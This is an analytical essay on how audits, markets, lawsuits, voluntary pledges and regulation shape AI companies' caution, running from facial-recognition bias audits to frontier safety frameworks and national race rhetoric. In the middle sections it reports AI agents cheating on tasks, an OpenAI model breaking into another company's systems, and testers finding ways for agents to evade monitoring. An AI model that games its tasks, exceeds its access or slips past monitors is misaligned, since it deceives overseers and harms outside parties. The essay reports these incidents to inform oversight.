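But the named companies may have been about to improve anyway. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, published in February 2018, IBM's Ruchir Puri said the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, so the work must have started around the middle of 2017, well before the auditors sent their results. Puri said the model wasn't specifically a response to the audit, though IBM did use it to address Buolamwini's questions. IBM also ended up not much better than Kairos, with an error rate of 17.0% on darker-skinned women compared with 22.5%. The test included only about 270 darker-skinned women, so that gap could be due to chance.

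Amazon disputed the audit's result. According to VentureBeat, Amazon said that an updated version of its software showed no difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, and complained that the researchers hadn't made clear how confident the software had to be for an answer to count. The confidence threshold does affect the measured error. IBM reported an error of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, a fifth of the auditors' figure, because it counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence.

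In *The Impact of Auditing for Algorithmic Bias*, Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor (2023) accepted that the follow-up didn't prove the audit had caused the improvement, but thought it clearly showed that companies could reduce the bias. Hadfield had earlier co-written the paper with Askell, which makes her one of the few people to have worked on both communities' accounts of what makes companies careful.

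The companies improved on the task that the auditors had measured, but police mostly use such software for a different task, identifying people. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms for checking whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM also built a more varied collection of faces to improve its software, but it took the photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

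### A competitor asks for a law

In December 2018, Microsoft's *Facial recognition* called for regulation to prevent "a commercial race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between social responsibility and market success. Its reasoning resembled that of Askell and colleagues, who cited Microsoft's views on the subject. Microsoft argued that market forces would work only if customers were well informed and able to test the products, and that some vendors wouldn't allow tests. It wanted a law that would open every vendor's online service to independent testers. It also wanted human review of important decisions and, except in emergencies, a court order before police could track a particular person in public.

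Microsoft had something to gain from compulsory testing. NIST had just ranked its algorithms at or near the top of 127, so testing would have hurt its weaker rivals more. Its statement is still useful evidence, because a large vendor was publicly describing its own market in the same terms as the race models.

Legislation came slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reports that a bill drawing heavily on Microsoft's proposals failed twice in Washington, the company's home state. The state did pass a narrower law on government use in 2020. Buolamwini didn't rely on publicity either, and in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019) she asked Congress to stop police from adopting the technology until proper rules existed.

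### The moratoria of June 2020

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM said it would stop selling "general purpose" facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft made a similar announcement the next day (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). For a few days, the companies seemed to be competing in the direction one of the ethics owners had hoped for.

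*Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists voluntary moratoria among the results of outside audits, along with lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. The audits surely helped, because they gave critics precise figures to quote. But *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years when the moratoria began, while the protests were new, which suggests that the protests explain the timing.

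The companies also gave up less business than their promises suggested. Microsoft wasn't selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time, according to Fortune (2020). Less famous companies such as NEC, Idemia and Gemalto dominated the government market, PBS reported, and faced much less pressure from protesters. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that if all the responsible companies withdrew, they would leave the market to companies "not prepared to take a stance". Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, continued selling to the police.

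Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass a law (Consumer Reports). Congress did not pass one in that time, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its ban indefinitely. A former employee later alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold the software to UK police despite the ban, which the company denied (Biometric Update). In 2023, IBM won a British government contract to match faces and other biometric data for border control and law enforcement. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* put its value at £54.7 million. Critics said the contract broke IBM's 2020 promise, but IBM could dispute this because the promise used the words "general purpose".

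The ethics community was therefore partly right to expect that outside pressure could change companies' conduct. Outside pressure improved several products and led three large vendors to restrict sales when they had little to lose by doing so.

### Do customers punish unsafe language models?

Facial recognition was easier to audit because the companies defined gender classification as a choice between two answers, and one researcher could test every product cheaply. It is much harder to measure how safe a language model is.

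The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers on their policies and conduct. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the others got a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI much more intelligent than people.

Meta's grade rose from an F to a D in the year after the index's first edition. Meta published its first frontier safety framework during that year, but it had promised governments one in May 2024, seven months before the first grades came out, so the index can't have been the original reason for the framework.

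Some customers put other things ahead of a developer's reputation for safety. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X. Six days later the company announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The two sides had presumably agreed on most of the terms before the scandal, but the scandal didn't stop the deal.

The best evidence of customers switching AI companies over safety commitments comes from the dispute over military AI. In February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon just after the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits on how its models could be used. The next day, Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones almost four times as often as the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. Within days OpenAI added wording to the agreement to rule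 out domestic surveillance of Americans. People could understand this difference between the companies without technical knowledge, but a difference in how well they monitor their models would be much harder for the public to follow.

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan tried to make one such difference visible by launching the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

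A company that ran 1,000 jobs under these conditions would get about eight dishonest results from the best model and more than 600 from the worst. Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations than these scenarios, so the real numbers could be much lower. But the best model's result shows that developers can achieve a low rate, as Microsoft's 1.5% did for facial recognition. A developer's reputation is a poor guide to how honest its models are, because Google's two models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the whole test.

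Markets might correct cheating, because the customer who pays for the work suffers from it. But a model that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, mainly harms outsiders, and the buyer may never learn of it.

The tracker is too new to have changed anything. A fair test of its effect would rerun it in about six months, using scenarios that developers hadn't seen, and include some models that were tested but not named in the first round. Without those unnamed models, we again couldn't separate the effect of publicity from ordinary progress.

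### Examiners who can only publish

Some faults are visible only from inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR much the same access as its own employees have, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed area and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

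The comparison with banks overstates the power of AI auditors. A bank examiner works for the government, which can order a bank to change what it does or close it. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic, which invited it in, could presumably ask it to leave. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a late finding may describe a model that most customers have stopped using. The AI Now Institute has warned that reliance on audits can entrench the industry's power and distract from remedies that would reduce it.

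Even so, examiners seem to have had some effect. Before OpenAI's new arrangement began, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and discovered that it covered no reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The attack on Hugging Face in the same month gave it another strong reason to do so, but the testers had identified the gap.

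Five days after METR published its estimate of how fast the models were improving, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The estimate may have hastened the disclosure, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers may have required the disclosure anyway.

### Lawsuits

Courts have so far had the clearest effect when the victim was a customer. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and that November the company stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI, which announced parental controls a week later. Both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press,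 but these changes restricted popular products in a very competitive market, which companies rarely do without a strong reason.

The two lawsuits of November 2026 concern harm to outsiders, the kind of harm for which Askell and colleagues expected liability to be weakest. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. The harm is easy to trace because one company's agents broke into another's systems. It would be much harder to hold a single developer liable for something like a general loss of trust in what people read online.

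Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI). They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported that month. An order against all five companies would stop any of them from gaining on the others, though it wouldn't bind DeepSeek. The case is difficult for the nonprofits, however, because private plaintiffs who use the state's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property.

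Neither case has produced a ruling, so it is too early to tell whether the lawsuits will make developers more careful. OpenAI's pauses and wider monitoring came before both lawsuits, although the company may have expected to be sued.

Lawsuits could also make companies less open. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, and California can quote OpenAI's published account of the signals it missed before the attack. A developer that had said less would have given its opponents less to use. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but their lawyers may also object when staff want to publish what went wrong.

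## Voluntary commitments: cooperation between rivals or a substitute for regulation

A company that expects lawsuits or new laws can promise to behave well before anyone forces it to, and AI developers have made many such promises since 2017. Existential safety and AI ethics researchers disagreed about these promises more sharply than about anything else. Existential safety writers hoped the promises would stop rivals from cutting precautions to get ahead of each other, while ethics writers suspected that companies made them mainly to avoid legislation.

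### Promises between rivals

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers and company leaders agreed on 23 principles for AI. One is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the principles. The document doesn't define corner-cutting or specify what a developer should do when a rival does it.

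OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it was worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions.

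In the 2013 race model, such a promise could make the leader safer. When capabilities are public and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader's level of safety equals its lead. A leader 0.3 ahead of OpenAI would choose a safety level of 0.3. If OpenAI dropped out and the next team were 0.8 behind, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8. But the leader would have to believe that OpenAI would drop out, and OpenAI alone decides which rivals are careful enough and close enough to deserve its help.

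The windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues later added to the race model, began as a proposed promise by companies to give away part of their profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested rates that rise in bands, like an income tax. A company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, for a total of $488 billion.

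Such a promise has a low expected cost while profits this large are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company had a 1% chance of reaching this level by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They mention a discount rate of about 10% a year. Using exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. They thought the low expected cost also made the promise legal, because American courts judge a donation by what directors knew when they agreed to it.

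O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI, for instance to people who lost their jobs to it. They conceded that taxes might be better overall, but expected a few companies to be easier to persuade than a political majority. Money from the clause could also go to people in other countries. In the fuller report from the Future of Humanity Institute, companies choose whether to adopt the clause but are bound by it once they do. A company might still hide its profits or refuse to pay.

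A developer might also fear signing alone, since rivals that kept all their profits could outcompete it. Bova and colleagues suggested that the clause take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that signing first would carry no risk. No leading developer has announced signing one, although doing so would cost very little at today's profits. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, slightly more than 0.1% of gross world product, and would have owed roughly $150 million.

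### Five conditions for keeping a promise

Askell and colleagues asked more generally when a company would keep a promise that its rival might break. Suppose developers A and B both promise to test their models for six months. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
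| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability p, A's expected payoff is 6p from keeping its own promise and 5p + 3(1 − p) from breaking it. A therefore keeps its promise only if p is above 75%. Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make A more likely to do so. The first raises A's confidence in B, and the other four lower the confidence A needs.

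| Condition | Example | What changes for A | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | B lets outsiders check its tests | A's estimate of p rises | 75% |
| Shared gains | Customers pay more when the whole industry tests properly | Both keep: 6 becomes 8 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A loses fewer customers when it alone tests | A alone keeps: 0 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Low advantage from defecting | Customers avoid a company that alone skips its tests | A alone breaks: 5 becomes 3 | 50% |
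| Shared losses | An accident would damage the whole industry | Both break: 3 becomes 1 | 50% |

Trust isn't always enough to make developers keep their promises. If A could earn 8 by being the only one to break its promise, it would do so even if it were certain that B would keep its own. The two developers who cut their testing in the report's first example face this problem, and only a change in the payoffs can solve it.

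A law that fines companies for breaking the promise lowers a company's payoff from breaking it, whether or not its rival keeps the promise. In the original table, a fine of 2 reduces the confidence A needs in B from 75% to 25%. With a fine above 3, A keeps its promise even if it expects B to cheat. Askell and colleagues recognised this effect of regulation, but they also hoped that companies would make cooperation more likely themselves. They suggested correcting exaggerated beliefs about how far rivals' interests conflict, doing safety research together, letting outsiders see more of the development process, and rewarding high standards. Any cooperation would have to comply with antitrust law.

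The table leaves out a good deal, as they acknowledged. Companies can keep a promise partly, or break it unintentionally because they didn't foresee the consequences. They may also disagree about whether someone has broken it, which is likely when the promise is as vague as the Asilomar principle. On the other hand, the table shows only a single round, and cooperation is easier between companies that deal with each other repeatedly.

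Askell and colleagues gave two examples of industries that police themselves. American chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies have an institute that inspects their plants. The institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. The nuclear example, from the existential safety community's main text on cooperation, supports what ethics writers were saying about voluntary promises.

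### Promises as a shield

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". At a conference, he had heard a member of DeepMind's ethics team stress how ethically the company behaved and blame the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner objected to ethics only when companies and governments offered it where people already had legal rights, because people can't go to court over a broken ethical principle.

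By 2019 at least 84 groups had published principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared them with the principles of medical ethics, which they resembled. He argued that principles can work in medicine because doctors have a common aim, a legal duty to their patients, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish them. AI developers had none of these to the same degree. Their legal duties were mainly to shareholders, and no licensing board could stop a careless engineer from working. Developers could also endorse a principle such as "fairness" while disagreeing about what it meant, so signing a statement did not limit what they built.

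Mittelstadt and Askell and colleagues described similar problems, but between different parties. Mittelstadt wrote that without a common goal, ethical decisions turn from a cooperative process into a competitive one. He meant a conflict between developers and the people their systems affect, while Askell and colleagues meant one between developers. Even if two companies trusted each other completely, they could still agree on standards that suited only themselves.

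Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, examined 21 sets of guidelines, including the OpenAI Charter, the Asilomar principles and three AI Now reports. He argued that companies' guidelines continually discourage binding law by suggesting to legislators that the industry can govern itself. His example was the Partnership on AI, whose members could point to their membership whenever somebody demanded regulation. He agreed with existential safety researchers that racing made precautions and cooperation less likely, and thought that even talking about a race had this effect, but he distrusted voluntary commitments as a remedy.

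Hagendorff reported that none of the 21 documents discussed existential threats or dangerous AGI. This is strange, because the sample includes the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about AGI, and the Asilomar principles, one of which is that developers should plan for existential risks. He may have wanted a longer discussion than these short texts offer, but the remark suggests how easily one community could overlook the other's central concern.

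*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, examined seven public statements, including OpenAI's and the Partnership on AI's, and objected that they took the building of AI for granted. The statements mostly called for experts to build it better, with little sense that anyone might limit it or decide not to build it. The Charter's pledge goes a little further, since OpenAI would give up its own project, but it would then help someone else finish the same thing.

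Whittaker and colleagues also argued that investors punish caution, citing falls in Facebook's and Twitter's share prices. The falls are poor evidence for this, because both came with results that showed weak growth in users or revenue. But if caution does cost a company money and nobody enforces its promises, the company will probably break them when they become expensive. This reasoning agrees with the payoff table, because a promise that nobody enforces doesn't change what a company gains by breaking it.

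The ethics writers showed convincingly that the promises were vague and unenforced. They had less evidence that the promises prevented regulation, because they relied mostly on how companies and officials talked about the subject. Legislators might have done nothing even if no company had published any principles.

### The engineers and the code

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code of ethics changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, for example about collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. They asked some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, while the others answered without it. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers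 in any scenario, for students or professionals. Murphy-Hill said in NC State's announcement (2018) that the researchers "were unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

Whittaker and colleagues cited this result, as did Hagendorff, who concluded that such codes had almost no effect. The experiment can't support that strong a conclusion. If the participants were split evenly, each group had about 84 people, and a comparison of two percentages would have a margin of error of around 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Most of the participants may also have already known, without a code, what they ought to do in a scenario about honesty.

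The experiment is also only loosely related to competition, because nobody's job or market share depended on the answers. Reading a general code for a few minutes is different from working at a company that has publicly promised not to build weapons, where a colleague can quote the promise in a meeting. More encouragingly, Whittaker and colleagues did mention that stories about real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, might make engineers think harder than a code does.

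### A standard for judging conduct

The best reply to the critics is that a promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Whittaker and colleagues, themselves critics, accepted that ethical principles provide statements "against which actions can be later judged" and teach people inside and outside a company about the risks. But they objected that judging a company afterwards gives nobody the power to stop it.

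In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that promised not to build weapons, or technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of human rights. When the press revealed its plan for a censored Chinese search engine, human rights groups and Google's own employees could argue that the company was breaking a rule it had just written. In July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project. The principles probably helped to end it, but the protests might have succeeded without them. Google had less success with outside oversight. It announced an external ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of the members.

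Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, presented at FAT*, warned against ethics washing by companies. Bietti also warned against the opposite error of dismissing ethics altogether, or "ethics bashing", because critics need moral arguments to explain what is wrong with the companies' behaviour.

Wagner proposed more practical criteria for telling a serious commitment from a weak one. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions and justify its choice of standards. It should not use ethics as a substitute for people's rights, and it should state what happens if its commitments conflict with the law. OpenAI's pledge to help a rival meets few of these criteria. No outsider has a say in whether the pledge's condition is met, and the Charter doesn't address how antitrust authorities might view one leading developer's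 decision to stop competing with another.

### From the White House to frontier safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, to share information about risks and to report publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so on paper they were a temporary measure rather than a replacement for law. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law covering those issues.

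Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies in 2025 on what they had disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so their conduct may have been better than their scores. But rivals can't observe undisclosed precautions either, so such precautions do little to build trust.

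Frontier safety frameworks are more precise, because they specify dangers to test for, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, included a promise to pause training if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

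The frameworks had some effect, which is evidence against the view that such promises are only for show. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy required. OpenAI gave up much more when it paused in August 2026, a decision partly prompted by its framework.

The Seoul agreement also gave critics a standard for judging companies. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety report. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company but could not make it publish earlier, as Whittaker and colleagues would have expected.

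### Promises that depend on rivals

The three leading American developers all added clauses to their frameworks that let them relax their commitments in response to what rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and to press the US government for regulation. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause that April, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

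A clause like this can strengthen a promise. The company no longer has to stay careful while a reckless rival takes the market, and rivals can see that cheating won't give them an advantage for long. In repeated games, conditional cooperation often works better than unconditional cooperation.

However, it works best between two companies that can see each other's actions. With more companies, the least careful one may set the standard for everybody. If each of six developers has an independent 90% chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all six do is only 53%. Every company can also argue that one more unsafe model adds little risk, and this argument becomes more persuasive as more companies use it. The clauses therefore describe how a race to the bottom could happen, although each company also promised to do something to slow it.

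In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. Its new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

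This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety promise. Anthropic did strengthen another part of its policy by promising regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of them. METR examined reports produced under this change later in 2026. Anthropic had replaced a promise to act with a promise to disclose, which helps rivals trust each other but doesn't make anybody slow down.

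OpenAI loosened its framework in some places and tightened it in others. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under the framework and said it would handle the problem through its rules for users. After the incidents of 2026 it added requirements. By November it was preparing safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough, and reviewing each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. It made these additions after its own failures and under heavy public pressure, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals' promises had reassured it.

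### Two older pledges

OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles eight years earlier, and James Manyika, another executive, explained Google's new principles in a blog post that referred to a global competition for leadership in AI. Google's pledge had lasted more than six years, longer than one might expect of a purely cosmetic promise. But Google could delete it without anyone else's approval, and by April 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

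The claim that companies would abandon unenforced promises once keeping them became burdensome was therefore partly right. Google and Anthropic both dropped important promises and cited competition in explaining why. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's extra protections are the main exceptions.

OpenAI has never acted on the Charter's pledge to stop competing with another developer, and it is unclear whether it should have. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI had believed this forecast, counted such AI as AGI and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, the Charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, would have been met. OpenAI could reasonably have doubted any of the three. Because outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met, they can't yet test the pledge,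 and it was never likely to reassure a rival.

### What companies asked legislators for

Companies that wanted to be careful but feared their rivals would be expected to welcome laws that bound everyone, whereas companies using voluntary commitments to avoid regulation would be expected to offer them to legislators in place of laws. Some companies did the first and others the second, and OpenAI did both at different times.

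In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The following month, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to avoid having its general-purpose systems classed as high-risk. The two positions were compatible, and also convenient for OpenAI, because the licensing would have applied to future models much more capable than those it was selling, while the European rules might have applied to its current products.

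The clearest attempt to replace law with promises came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules for such models. The proposal was almost exactly what Wagner had warned about. It failed, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposed legal duties on these developers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

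In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that were very expensive to train to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue them if they didn't. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

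A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Besides publishing safety reports, large developers must now publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model for this requirement. This is a success for people who defended voluntary commitments as a first step, and none of the ethics critics discussed here seems to have expected it. However, each developer still writes its own framework, so the commitments the law enforces may be weak.

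The use of voluntary commitments to avoid regulation was clearer in federal politics. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, citing competition with China as one reason. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed this, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz then helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted stricter state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

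AI ethics researchers expected companies to use voluntary promises to resist regulation, and they were partly right. OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits that expectation very well. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits Askell and colleagues' account better, because a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when its rivals have to publish one too. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, so its lobbying doesn't prove that it was more public-spirited than OpenAI.

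### The five conditions in practice

By 2026 none of the five conditions was strong enough for a company to safely keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage. The companies had some reason to trust each other, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body for safety research, in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models and published the results in the summer of 2025. Askell and colleagues had recommended these kinds of cooperation. But the companies couldn't see much of each other's unreleased work, and the clauses in their frameworks show that they were preparing for a rival to cheat.

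How much companies expect to gain from shared caution depends on how dangerous they think AI is. A developer that expects a catastrophe sees a large benefit in everyone slowing down, while one that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees only a delay to its products. Promises can't bring their estimates of the risks closer together, but better evidence could.

Acting alone sometimes hurt companies less than they feared. Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot in 2022 and still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. When it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, it lost government business but gained many ordinary users. A less successful company might not have survived either decision, and Anthropic evidently still considered stopping alone too damaging to promise.

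The attack on Hugging Face was a warning to every developer, but California sued only OpenAI. A penalty for the company at fault makes carelessness less advantageous, but a loss shared by its careful rivals would also give them a reason to monitor it. The nonprofits' lawsuit against five companies comes closer to a shared loss, though it has little chance of stopping them all.

The law has done the most to reduce the advantage of breaking a promise, but its effect depends on the size of the penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million. Even that might not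 outweigh the value of several months' lead, and the Commission gained the power to impose such fines only in August 2026.

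## The claim of a race between nations

A government could make its fines large enough to outweigh the benefit of a lead of several months. But if it believes its country is racing another, it may not want to slow its own companies down. By 2017 many politicians and executives were describing AI as a race between countries. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

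Researchers in both communities objected to this language. Existential safety writers feared it would help start a real race that left too little time for precautions. Ethics writers thought it gave American technology companies an excuse to avoid regulation and grounds to ask for public money, whether or not a race existed.

### The risks of talking, racing and winning

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, AIES 2018) distinguished three sources of danger. Talk of a race can do harm by itself, because people who think the winner takes everything have little patience for public consultation, and governments that see each other as opponents find it harder to cooperate. If countries race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and armed conflict becomes more likely. If one side wins, a small group may hold enormous power, and nobody can guarantee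 that it will use that power well. Better safety techniques wouldn't remove this last danger, since it arises even if the winner's AI works as intended.

The payoff table for two developers, in which each keeps its promise only if it is more than 75% confident in the other, shows how talk of a race could lead to one. Two governments in the same position would both hold back if each were 80% confident in the other. If a year of speeches about a race then lowered one government's confidence to 70%, it would start racing and the other would respond by racing too, although only the first government's confidence had changed beforehand. This can happen only if confidence is already close to the threshold. If racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, both governments would race without any speeches. Talk that presents a rival's success as a disaster could also increase enmity, in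 the sense used in the 2013 race model.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted AI researchers to describe the work as a shared priority for the good of the world instead of a race, and to point out that every country gains when AI in safety-critical settings is reliable everywhere. They also thought that visibly responsible development would help keep the public's trust. These alternatives suit medicine and transport much better than weapons, because a defence ministry worried about another country's drones has little reason to adopt them.

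### A reason not to regulate

In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the most vocal in warning of a race. It restated the argument with more evidence in *US-China AI Race* (2023).

Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook. In April 2018 a photographer at a congressional hearing captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that rules requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A year later Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies.

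Industry groups made the argument more systematically. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former senior security officials then made similar points in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

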